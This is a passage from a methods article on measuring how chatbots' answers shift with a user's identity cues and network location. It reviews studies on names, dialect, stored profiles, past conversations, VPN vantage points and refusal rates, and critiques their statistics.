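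This is the largest of the studies here and the closest to ordinary use, but its headline number counts only harmful stereotypes, not every difference between answers. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's on gender and less well on race, particularly for Hispanic names. The rate of stereotypes was also about twice as high when the name was stored in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's standing instructions.

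*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) is often cited alongside such results, but it measured how well people's traits predict their judgements, such as whether a post is toxic or an email polite. Across ten data sets, age, gender, politics and similar variables explained at most about 11% of the variance in *human* judgements. Giving models a description of a person only modestly improved their predictions of that person's judgements. Neither analysis involved a user with a persona asking a chatbot for anything.

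Their result is still useful as a standard for personalisation. If a person's traits predict so little about what they find offensive, a chatbot that tailored its judgements strongly to those traits would be wrong about many of its users. Voting was the exception, with traits that included political attitudes and behaviour explaining about 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

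### How a small average can hide a large effect

The rare stereotypes in Eloundou and colleagues' study are compatible with the very different neighbourhoods in Kantharuban and colleagues' study. This is partly because the cues differ, since a name hints at a race and "I am Black" states it. Small averages and large effects can also occur in the same data.

One reason the average shift can be small is that a persona mainly changes answers that were already in doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persona multiplies the odds of the advice "see a doctor" by 1.5 on every question. If the model would have given that advice 98% of the time, the rate rises to 98.7%. If it would have done so 50% of the time, the rate rises to 60%. In a test with 90 questions of the first kind and ten of the second, the average shift is 1.6 percentage points, even though the rate rises by 10 points on each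 of the ten.

This may be why random descriptions hurt accuracy more on biomedical questions, which the models got right about half the time, than on trivia, which most of them got right about 90% of the time. It can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy hardly changed on the expert-level science questions, which were just as hard. A model can be consistently wrong about a question, which leaves little uncertainty for a persona to affect.

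An average difference can also be small because it includes tasks that identity can't affect. Most requests to ChatGPT leave little room for gender to change the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user types "44:4" as a division problem, and ChatGPT answers 11 for both Melissa and Anthony. When a request is ambiguous, the name can affect how ChatGPT interprets it. Asked for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, ChatGPT chose between the two meanings at different rates for different names. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

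Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In Kearney and colleagues' data, answers to many questions changed with who seemed to be asking, but there was little average bias. Small effects that partly cancel out would produce this pattern.

Averages can hide differences in the range of recommendations users get. Two users might get equally good lists that start with the same famous brand but have different names below it, or one user's list might be much narrower. When Black users stated their race, both Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the Black share of the neighbourhoods they recommended. But Llama recommended only a handful of places, which contained 7.8% of the Black residents of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, while Gemini's recommendations contained more than half.

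Along with the mean, a study should therefore report how much the effect varies across questions and, for lists, how many different items each group saw. These figures would show most of what the mean leaves out.

### Have the effects shrunk?

Shifts in factual accuracy probably shrank between 2024 and 2025, at least in some model families. Random descriptions lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's trivia score by 28 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by less than one. The evidence from Llama is mixed. Between Llama 3.2 and the much larger Llama 4, the loss on biomedical questions fell from 8.0 to 4.3 points, but the loss on SimpleQA rose from 0.5 to 2.4. Eloundou and colleagues also found fewer gender stereotypes in every model after GPT-3.5 Turbo.

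Jack and colleagues found a clear effect on recommendations in both 2026 models they tested. GPT-5.4 mini had a larger gap at high reasoning effort than at low. These results can't show whether the effect has grown or shrunk since 2024, because Kantharuban and colleagues measured the population of neighbourhoods and Jack and colleagues measured overlap between lists of brands.

The studies of facts and advice described here used models from 2025 or earlier, so we can only guess whether the improvement in the Claude models extends to those on sale now. It may not for advice, because companies have since built chatbots that remember more about their users and adapt more to them.

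### What size of effect to plan for

The ranges below are a starting point for a study of one model that compares users on the same questions. They leave out the oldest models where newer ones exist.

| Outcome | Hinted identity, such as a name or past chats | Stated identity |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | About 0, or up to 2–3 points on politically charged facts | 0–3 points, or 3–9 on questions like the biomedical ones |
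| Advice | Up to 2–3 points on yes-or-no questions, or about $400 on a salary | Probably larger, especially for combined identities, but poorly measured |
| Recommendations | 0–7 points in the demographic make-up of a list | 13–48 points, from the results for Black users |

Refusals are hard to summarize in such a table because they hardly changed with the user in most models, but tripled in one model for a particular combination of education and origin. Researchers interested in refusals should include sensitive topics and combined cues, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

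Detecting effects as small as those in the left-hand column takes many more questions. In the earlier example, 175 questions with five answers each were enough to detect a fall of 3 points when the effect varied moderately between questions. Under the same assumptions, detecting a fall of 1 point takes about 1,570 questions. A study that changes only the user's name and asks a couple of hundred factual questions will most likely miss any effect the name has.

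## Choosing and checking the signal of identity

A chatbot may barely react to a user's name but change half of a list of neighbourhoods when the same user states their race. Researchers studying identity therefore have to choose a persona cue, and every cue changes something besides the trait of interest. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several cues for the same groups. All the examples in the table except the third come from that paper.

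| Cue | Example for a Black man | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A memory line: "User name is Tyrone" | The age, class, religion or family origin that the name suggests |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | The wording, formality and reading level of the question |
| Stated identity | "I'm a Black man" in the user's message | The model may assume the user wants an answer tailored to this |
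| Stored profile line | A memory line: "User is a Black male" | The prompt's format, and where in it the detail appears |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | The topic, length and tone, and the chatbot's own earlier replies |

Some of the names in that study suggest more than race and gender. The researchers took the 50 names most strongly associated with each group from each of three sources. One list of White men's names includes Avrohom, Patryk and Vasilios, which also suggest a religion or a family's country of origin. Among the Black women's names, Hattie and Minnie suggest someone much older than Jamiya does.

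### What the hiring audits had to rule out

Researchers who study hiring faced this problem long before chatbots. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 sent, compared with one for about every 15 with Black-sounding names. The researchers had considered signalling race by listing membership of a minority organisation, but thought that would convey more than race.

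"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" used names that were much more common among either Black or white babies born in Massachusetts from 1974 to 1979. For each name, the study then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with that name. Maurice and Jerome failed this test because many people didn't perceive them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

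Employers might still have assumed that Lakisha came from a poorer family than Emily. The researchers checked the average education of mothers who had given their children each name, and found that it had little relationship to callback rates. A better neighbourhood address also helped Black-sounding names no more than White-sounding ones, which is hard to explain if employers were mainly worried about class. These findings are good evidence against the class explanation, though the researchers concede in a footnote that the experiment technically measured the effect of how Black or White a *name* sounds.

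Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, stated the general requirement. Let *Z* be the cue, with values 0 and 1, and let *B* be what the reader believes about everything except the trait being studied. A cue isolates the trait only if

*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0)

They call this *information equivalence*, and it fails easily. They told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, describing it as a democracy to some and as a non-democracy to others. People who read "democracy" were also more likely to think the country was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Any of these beliefs could affect their support for attacking it. The researchers found this by asking directly about the background traits, and a chatbot study can run the same check.

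They also tried three remedies. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Spelling out background details fixed beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. The most effective remedy was a story in which the trait came about by chance. In one version, a president survives an assassination attempt and the country stays democratic, and in the other the president dies and the army takes over.

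A chatbot study of unemployment could use the same idea, with a user who lost their job because the whole factory closed. Such a story is hard to invent for race. When Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment on welfare applicants called Emily or Latoya, adding a rating of each applicant's work evened out many of the differences in what readers assumed about the two women, but not those about their childhood class or whether they would have another child soon.

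Two older proposals for studying race avoid asking what would happen if the same person had a different race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study the effect of the race a decision-maker perceives. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of components, so a researcher can study exposure to one cue or change one component. Both suit chatbot studies well, since a researcher who can't change who a user is can still change what the model reads.

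### Four cues for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether studies that use different cues reach the same conclusions. They asked three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2) for advice on health, salaries and the law, adapting questions that Kearney and colleagues had compiled. Each answer had to be "Yes", "No" or a single number, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

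Each of the 14,440 questions had 1,025 versions: 600 with a name, 400 with a past conversation, 23 with a stored description of the user, one in African American Vernacular English and one with no cue. Much of the total of 14.8 million prompts comes from recombining the same material, because the questions describe only 185 sets of symptoms, 100 job profiles and 197 legal situations.

The researchers first calculated how far each cue *shifted* the answer to each question:

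shift(question, cue) = average answer with the cue − average answer with no cue

For each model, this gives every cue a list of shifts, one per question. Each pair of cues was then compared using the Pearson correlation between their lists, averaged over the three models. The correlation is 1 if two cues push the same questions up and down in the same proportions, and near 0 if their shifts are unrelated.

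| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White versions of the same cue | 0.98 |
| Different cues for the same group | 0.66 |
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and stored descriptions | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Changing the type of cue therefore altered the pattern of answers much more than changing the user's race did. But a correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean that Black and White users got equally favourable answers. These invented shifts, in percentage points, show how often a model says "see a doctor":

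| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black user | +4 | −2 | +10 | 0 | +3 |
| White user | +9 | +3 | +15 | +5 | +8 |

The correlation is exactly 1, even though the White user is told to see a doctor 5 percentage points more often on every question. Correlation depends only on how each list varies around its own average, so a gap between the averages doesn't affect it.

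The shared baseline also affects these correlations. The researchers subtracted the same no-cue answers for every cue, and they had only one such answer per question for GPT-5.2 and three for the other models. If one of those answers happened to be an unusual "No", every cue would seem to push the answer to that question towards "Yes".

If no cue had any effect, the shifts for names and past conversations would still correlate at nearly 1, because each is an average over about a hundred versions per race and would consist almost entirely of the same chance errors in the baseline. The dialect shifts come from only as many answers as the baseline, which adds a second error of the same size. If *v* is the variance of the baseline error, dialect and names would correlate at *v*/√(*v* × 2*v*), or 0.71. So chance may explain part of dialect's low figure, and the shared baseline probably raises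 the others. Subtracting a separate set of no-cue answers for each cue would avoid the shared error. The figure of 0.70 for past conversations is harder to dismiss, because a shared baseline would make the cues look more alike than they are.

### When the direction depends on the cue

Tonneau and colleagues looked for bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, some cues made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely. Gender cues also gave conflicting results in eight of the nine combinations.

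They then set the reference to the direction that most cues agreed on. A study using only one cue would have reached a different conclusion in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

These counts don't show that the reversals were large. Names and past conversations mostly gave ratios close to 1, and with this many prompts even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The dialect comparison has no White counterpart. It compares African American Vernacular English with standard English that carries no identity cue, so the result includes any effect of informal wording in general.

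The cues may produce different results partly because the models often don't detect the intended trait. The researchers asked the models to classify the user behind each prompt as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue that each model classified as coming from a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored description | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
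| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Past conversations | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The list that GPT-5.2 recognised least often includes Maurice and Jerome, the two names that had failed the test in Chicago.

OLMo 2 never classified a dialect user as Black, yet dialect produced bigger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. Evidently, the wording alone can change the answers. Past conversations raised the reading level by about five American school grades, while dialect lowered it by about two thirds of a grade.

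In a regression on GPT-5.2's salary advice, the race the model inferred mattered more than the race the researchers cued. Inferring that the user was Black was associated with a suggested salary about $1,240 higher, compared with about $240 for cuing a Black user. However, the models inferred "Black" mostly when the prompt stated it, and the regression didn't control for the type of cue. Some of the $1,240 may therefore be an effect of stating any identity.

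### Labels and real conversations

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares six cues to a user's identity on seven models. Four of the cues were a name or a stated identity, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were a past conversation written by a person and one written by a model. The ten personas differed in age, gender or race. The four tasks were answering Kearney and colleagues' questions, judging medical claims, judging disputes from Reddit and writing about political issues.

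Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues, compared with 0.66 in the other study. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while the other study correlated shifts from a baseline. Correlations between answers are higher because they include differences between questions that persist whatever the cue. For example, chatbots recommend seeing a doctor more often for chest pain than for hiccups.

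The cues still led to different findings about groups. The researchers looked for significant differences between personas in 24 combinations of task and trait.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Past conversation written by a person | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Human conversations produced differences in nine combinations, and in only two of those did any other cue produce exactly the same differences. On the Reddit disputes, human conversations tended to lower the models' accuracy for White users and raise it for Black users, while stated identities did the opposite. Older users got salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher than younger ones, but only when they stated their age. The researchers suspect that a model treats a stated identity as a request to take it into account. If so,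 a study that uses only stated identities will overestimate how much identity matters for users who never mention it.

The results for human conversations are less certain than they look. Each persona had only five conversations, but the statistical test treated the thousands of answers that followed as independent observations. This is the same mistake as treating every prompt made from ten templates as independent. If the effects of individual conversations differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of five has a standard error of 6.3 points. With 50 per group, it falls to 2 points. Some of the nine differences may therefore come from what those few people happened to talk about.

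### Topic as a stand-in for the group

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) examined the topics of more than 34,000 past conversations. They added questions about health, benefits, law, politics and salaries to each conversation and gave the result to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

The differences between groups were small even where they were significant. The most distinct groups got salary suggestions about $360 apart on average and $571 at most. But individual conversations could move the suggestion by up to $20,000 and the share of "Yes" answers by up to 50 points.

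The conversation's topic predicted the answers best. Llama suggested higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budgeting or looking for a job. Some links are hard to explain. For example, people who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

Conversation topics can create a gap between groups even if the model doesn't infer who the user is. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary suggestions. The researchers also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits of the users from their conversations. Only its guesses for gender and English proficiency did better than always choosing the most common answer.

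The researchers compared pairs of users who did or didn't share a topic and a demographic group. The table shows the average difference between Gemma's two salary suggestions.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A different topic adds about $180 to the difference, and a different group adds $14 or less. But this doesn't show that topic explains most of the gap *between groups*. When the researchers added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographic traits fell by a median of only about 14%. Their topic categories were sometimes broad, so the true reduction may be larger. Still, their conclusion that topic is the main driver of demographic bias is stronger than this figure supports.

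A researcher who compares past conversations from men and women to learn how a model reacts to gender should match the conversations by topic. Tonneau and colleagues did this for one of their two sets of conversations, in which all four people in a comparison had started from the same opening message.

### Placebo cues

A *placebo cue* is added text with the same form as a persona cue but without its meaning. It shows how much the answers would have changed even without that meaning.

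In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam cases. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. Without the paraphrase result, a researcher might report that one diagnosis in seven depends on gender.

They also repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to a patient's gender and to writing style. When they compared each change in gender or style with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can detect some effects, because it found a small gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

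These cases describe a patient, not the user, but the same comparison works for persona cues. It should include the direction of the changes as well as their number. If paraphrasing changes 14% of answers in random directions and a woman's name changes 14% from "see a doctor" to "wait", only the name has a worrying effect.

The right placebo depends on the cue:

- **Stated identity or stored profile line.** Use a trait that has nothing to do with the question. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of models that play users, used "punctual" and "detail-oriented".
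- **Dialect.** Use a paraphrase in standard English that changes about as many words.
- **Past conversation.** Keep the conversation and replace the telling details. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes generated dialogues with one identity cue in each of the user's messages, and matching versions with neutral text in place of the cues.
- **Name.** No name is completely neutral, so use a second name from the same group. The difference between Tyrone and Darnell shows how much the answers move when the name changes but the intended race doesn't. (A study of location has an easier option, since "Unknown" can go where the country would be.)

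A placebo matters most when the study compares a persona with no persona, or when a cue, such as dialect, has no counterpart. If both groups get a memory line in the same format, the average effect of the format mostly cancels out when the groups are compared.

### A procedure for one trait

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives Black and White Americans different advice about unexplained weight loss.

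1. **Use several kinds of cue.** She might choose a name in memory, a stated identity and a past conversation. They should be things that users really reveal, because a result for a cue that nobody uses says little about real conversations.
2. **Use several examples of each.** Twenty names per group may be enough, but past conversations vary so much in their effects that she may need a hundred or more. She should choose names that suggest similar ages and classes in both groups, and match the conversations by topic.
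3. **Add a placebo for each kind of cue,** and run it at the same time and as many times as the real cues.
4. **Check what each cue conveys.** In a separate conversation, she can show the model the cued message and ask for the user's likely race, age, education and income. Race should differ between the groups and the other traits should not. She should also ask people, since cues that seem obvious to a researcher often aren't. When *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested 140 candidate cues for traits such as religion, caste and age on human raters, only 60 passed.
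5. **Report each cue separately.** Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range across cues instead of one pooled figure. If a name lowers the rate of "see a doctor" by 1 point and a stated identity raises it by 4, the average of +1.5 describes neither.

The check in step 4 has limits. The race a model guesses when asked may not be what influences its advice, and some models may answer "unknown" because they tend to avoid guessing. If a cue fails the check but still changes the answers, as dialect did with OLMo 2, the effect is real but the researcher can't attribute it to perceived race.

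A study's conclusion should match the cue it tested. A study of names can support the claim that "the chatbot recommended a doctor less often when its memory contained a name common among Black Americans." The broader claim that "the chatbot gives Black users worse medical advice" needs evidence from several cues or from real users, because it also covers people who may write differently, talk about other things or never give their name.

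### When the bundle is what matters

In Chile, a name like María Quispe signals both ethnicity and social status, and a woman with that name can't signal one without the other. Abeliuk and colleagues regard this bundling as "intrinsic to the phenomenon" rather than a flaw, and argue that separating the traits artificially would make a study cleaner but less realistic. They recommend interpreting the effect of a name as a response to all the traits it signals, and adding other kinds of cue when a study concerns a single trait.

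This is right if the researcher wants to compare what two groups of users actually receive. In the notation used earlier, that gap is

Σ *w*(*c* | group 1) *S*(*c*) − Σ *w*(*c* | group 2) *S*(*c*)

where *w*(*c* | group) is the share of the group's use that happens in context *c*. Class, dialect and topic all belong in this gap, because the groups really do differ in them. If younger people get lower salary suggestions because they talk more about looking for work, they still get lower suggestions. Matching the conversations by topic would remove part of what the researcher set out to measure.

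The argument doesn't work for the *effect of one factor*. If a regulator asks whether a chatbot treats people differently because of their ethnicity, a researcher can't tell from a gap between its answers to María Quispe and to a woman with a high-status surname, since class could explain all of it. The researcher needs names that separate the two traits as far as possible, or a crossed design. Abeliuk and colleagues crossed gender with status, using Chilean first names and surnames and requests for advice in Spanish. GPT-4o mini's employment advice was more positive in tone for users with high-status names, Qwen-2.5's was more positive for those with low-status names, and Qwen-3.6's did not differ significantly in tone.

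Keeping the bundle intact also requires using cues about as often as they occur in the group. Researchers usually pick the most distinctive names, which make an effect easier to detect but don't represent the group. Abeliuk and colleagues took their surnames from the three highest-status and three lowest-status groups in their data, so their results describe people at the two ends of the status scale and probably overstate the difference between more typical users.

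## Varying the user's location

Unlike race or age, a user's location can affect an answer even if nothing in the text reveals it, because a company can usually work out from the network connection which country a user is connecting from. The company can then give the model this information, choose local search results or apply a rule for that country. A researcher studying location has to decide which of these she is testing and keep the others the same.

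### How location reaches an answer

A user in England and a user in India could get different answers to the weight-loss question for any of the reasons in this table.

| Route | Example | Part of a plain API request? | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location text | A hidden line, "Location: India" | No, unless the researcher adds it | Change the country in the line |
| Web search | The chatbot reads Indian health sites | Only with search on | Change the place that the search uses |
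| Rules by country | The company blocks its service or filters some topics | Yes, if the company checks the network address | Connect from another country |
| Wording | "I've lost half a stone, should I ring my GP?" | Yes | Rewrite the question |

ChatGPT may use a remembered location to word a search, so a user who once mentioned living in Mumbai might get Indian web pages while visiting London. A *virtual private network* (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server in another place, would change this user's apparent location but not the location ChatGPT has stored.

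A query's *vantage point* is the network location it comes from. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models through the companies' APIs from vantage points in 12 countries. The connections succeeded everywhere, but only DeepSeek answered queries from Cuba and Iran. The other companies replied that they did not serve the country. Companies may also have milder rules than refusing service, such as filtering political questions more strictly in some places, but outsiders usually have to infer these from the answers.

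### Location, language and topic

A user in Berlin is more likely than one in Chicago to write in German and to ask about German politics. A study that sends each country's own questions, in its own language, from its own territory therefore changes three things at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses sensitive questions at these rates:

| | Question in English | Question in Zulu |
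|---|---|---|
| Sent from London | 20% | 32% |
| Sent from Johannesburg | 21% | 33% |

A researcher who asks in English from London and in Zulu from Johannesburg finds a gap of 13 points, 12 due to language and one to location.

The language of a question can also change which country the model assumes, as Wang and Suresh found with questions about taxes and benefits. Translating a question can therefore change which country's law the model applies, even if the user's location stays the same.

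Location can also change the language of the answer. BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues, in *Using LLMs for News* (2026), used a VPN to send one English request to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from 18 countries. All three chatbots sometimes replied in the local language. A researcher who compares the length or tone of such answers may be comparing, say, Japanese with English, so she should record the language of every answer as a result. She can also run a second set with "Answer in English" added to the request, which makes the answers easier to compare but no longer shows what users would normally get.

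The places a question mentions are separate from the user's location. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. Models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive regimes. This finding concerns the government in the request. To learn whether the user's location also matters, a researcher would have to send the same request about the same government from several countries.

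Keeping language and topic constant isolates the effect of location. To estimate the answers people in each country receive, the researcher should instead use that country's mix of languages and topics. People in Johannesburg, for example, ask some of their questions in Zulu.

### Adding a country's name to the context

Col and Chan tested location text on its own. They paired each of 100 open-ended requests that had nothing to do with place, such as writing a metaphor about time, with all 193 countries. They put the country's name in a profile in the user's message, the system prompt or both. The table shows how often each model named the user's country in its answer.

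| Where the country's name was | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in user's message | 16.0% | 17.2% | 9.3% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| System prompt | 3.8% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| Both | 11.1% | 24.4% | 10.3% | 31.7% | 21.5% |

The rate was at most 0.04% for every model when the context included no location. When the profile named Kiribati, Qwen wrote that "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

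For Llama, adding the location line raised the share of answers that named the user's country from 0.04% to 31.7%, or about 790-fold. The study doesn't show how much more often Llama mentioned countries in general. The 0.04% is 8 of 19,300 answers, and an answer counted only if it named the one country, out of 193, that the researchers had paired with it. If 8% of the answers had each named a country at random, about 8 would have matched by chance (19,300 × 0.08 / 193), so Llama may have mentioned countries fairly often even without the location line. The 790-fold figure is also imprecise because the baseline is only eight answers, and any multiple from about 400 to 1,800 would be consistent with the data.

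Claude named the country four times as often when its name was in the user's message as when it was in the system prompt, but GPT-5-nano named it slightly more often when it was in the system prompt. Including the name in both places lowered Claude's rate compared with including it only in the user's message. These rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular app, where the location line may appear among thousands of words of other instructions.

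Col and Chan had a program search each answer for the name of the user's country or any word in that name longer than three letters. This can miss real references to the country. An answer about Sydney, like one they list among their examples, wouldn't count for Australia unless it also contained the country's name. The search can also count accidental matches, since "united" would match the United Kingdom and "islands" the Solomon Islands. All five models named the user's country most often when it was in Oceania, and the matching rule may have contributed to that.

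The exact rates in the paper are uncertain for two reasons. First, one version of the system prompt told the model to "avoid being generic", which makes it likely to use the user's country if that is the only specific detail in the context. Second, the appendix gives other wordings without this instruction, so it is unclear which prompt produced which results. A small experiment with and without the instruction would show how much it mattered.

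The paper also gives inconsistent figures for Llama with the profile in the user's message. It reports a count of 1,714 and a rate of 22.29%, but 1,714 out of 19,300 answers is 8.9%, and 22.29% would be about 4,300 answers. The profile had less than half the effect of the system prompt on this model if the count is right, and about the same effect if the rate is right. The highest rate, 31.7%, does match its count.

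Even if all the rates are right, they don't show that the models did anything wrong. A user in Kiribati might enjoy the metaphor or find it patronising. The finding matters more to a researcher who uses accounts in different countries to study something else, such as the quality of short stories. The stories may differ in setting because of a line she never sees. Training may not remove the effect. Col and Chan trained Llama and Qwen on examples in which different countries led to the same neutral answer, and the rates hardly changed.

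### The "Unknown" test

A location line might change an answer even without naming a country, because any user profile might make the model write something more personal. To test this, Col and Chan replaced the country with "Unknown" as a placebo cue. They report that Llama's rate was still 12 to 72 times the baseline.

However, an answer in this condition counted if it contained the word "Unknown", whether or not it named a real place. The word appeared in 0.5% of answers with the profile, 2.2% with the system prompt and 2.9% with both. The baseline of 0.04% was the rate at which answers named the assigned country, so dividing these rates by it compares two different events. The paper doesn't give the rate at which "unknown", a common enough word in stories, appeared when there was no location line.

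In some of these answers, the model evidently treated the placeholder as the name of a place. One was set "in the kingdom of Unknown", and another recommended holiday spots for "Unknown locals". App developers who leave a placeholder in the field may get similar answers, but these examples don't show that an empty profile makes answers mention more real places.

A better test would count the same thing in every condition, such as whether the answer names any real country or city:

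| Condition | Invented result | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No location line | 8% | |
| "Location: Unknown" | 11% | The effect of having a location line |
| "Location: India" | 30% | The effect of naming a country |

With these numbers, the form of the line would account for 3 of the 22 extra points. The researcher could also try a second placeholder, such as "Location: not provided", which a model is less likely to mistake for the name of a place.

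### Asking for the news in 18 countries

When a chatbot searches the web, the user's location can determine which pages it retrieves. News is a good subject for studying this because people in different countries might reasonably want different answers. For six days in February 2026, BhanuSree and colleagues asked the three chatbots "Give me todays news" three times a day from each of their 18 vantage points. They used private browser windows to avoid personalisation and collected 972 answers.

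The researchers measured how local each answer was by finding every place it mentioned and calculating the average distance from the user. They rescaled this so that 0 meant entirely local and 1 meant the most distant. Answers for users in France scored 0.25 and those for users in Argentina 0.63. They conclude that chatbots favour the news of the global North even for users in the South.

This may be true, but the measure would give Argentina a higher score than France even if every user got the same answer, because France is closer to many of the places that make international news. An answer that mentions London, Kyiv and Washington, for example, names cities that are on average about 2,800 km from Paris and about 10,800 km from Buenos Aires.

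A researcher can correct for this by taking the answers that the chatbot gave to users elsewhere at the same time and calculating how far the places in them are from Buenos Aires. If the places in the answers sent to Argentina are no closer than that, the chatbot hasn't localised the news at all, but if they are much closer, it has, however high the raw score. The study's own data would be enough for this comparison.

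BhanuSree and colleagues also counted which countries appeared in the answers, and the United States appeared often for every location. Distance doesn't distort this count, so it is better evidence for their conclusion. It still needs a baseline, such as how often the United States appears in each country's main newspapers during the same week. The study also covered only six days, and one large event can dominate the news for that long.

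### More than 700,000 answers from 12 countries

Lipphardt and colleagues ran a much larger study, which was not about web search. They collected 1,118 statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally unsafe subjects, which they expected to provoke refusals or evasive answers. They translated the statements into 13 languages and sent a selection to the eight models from their 12 vantage points. They also ran several models on their own servers, where the user's network location has no effect. In total they collected more than 700,000 answers.

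The researchers classed an answer as *moderated* if it refused, dodged the question, buried the information under warnings or misled the user. Results differed widely between the automatic classifiers they used, so the overall level of moderation is uncertain. They asked each question only once under each set of conditions, so it is unknown how much the answers would vary between identical runs.

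The researchers sent the selected statements in every language from every country where a model was available, so they could separate the effect of location from that of language. Moderation rates ranged from 22.4% for Portuguese prompts to 33.8% for Zulu ones. Russia had the highest rate of any country, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. In the slides for their conference talk, Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that location had a small impact and language a large one, but that the choice of model and the content of the question had the largest.

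The paper's abstract is less clear about this. It reports relative differences of up to 60% "across locations", but its examples, 14.3% for German and 24.9% for Zulu, are the rates of evasive answers by *language*, averaged over all the vantage points.

The result for Zulu could reflect a poor command of the language rather than caution. The researchers count irrelevant and factually wrong answers as moderation, and a model that writes poor Zulu would give more of both. It would then seem to moderate more even if it were no more reluctant to answer.

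### How the mix of models can create a gap

Because of the companies' blocks, different models answered in different countries, so Russia's higher rate could come from the models rather than the location. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that regulation, culture or infrastructure might explain it.

| Vantage point | Models that answered |
|---|---|
| United States, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | All eight |
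| China | DeepSeek and two Gemini models |
| Russia | DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 |
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek |

Let *r*(*m*, *l*) be the moderation rate of model *m* at location *l*, and let *w*(*m* | *l*) be that model's share of the answers collected there. The average rate at the location is

*M*(*l*) = Σ *w*(*m* | *l*) *r*(*m*, *l*)

Even if every model behaves identically everywhere, *M* will vary between locations when the shares vary.

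Judging by the published rates, this could matter a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 38.4% of its answers, the highest rate of any model, DeepSeek's online version moderated 30.3%, and GPT-4.1 moderated 20.6%, the lowest. These three average 29.8%, which happens to equal the study's average across locations. GPT-4.1 didn't answer in Russia, and without it the other two average 34.3%. Removing that one model raises the average by 4.6 points, more than Russia's excess of 3.2 points.

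The same calculation works for the three models that did answer in Russia. The paper shows Grok 2's rate only in a chart, but it must lie between the lowest and highest rates, 20.6% and 38.4%. Giving the three models equal weight, the expected rate for Russia is between

(38.4 + 30.3 + 20.6) / 3 = 29.8% and (38.4 + 30.3 + 38.4) / 3 = 35.7%

The observed 33.0% is near the middle of this range. If Grok's rate was about 30%, the mix of models would explain Russia's figure without any effect of location.

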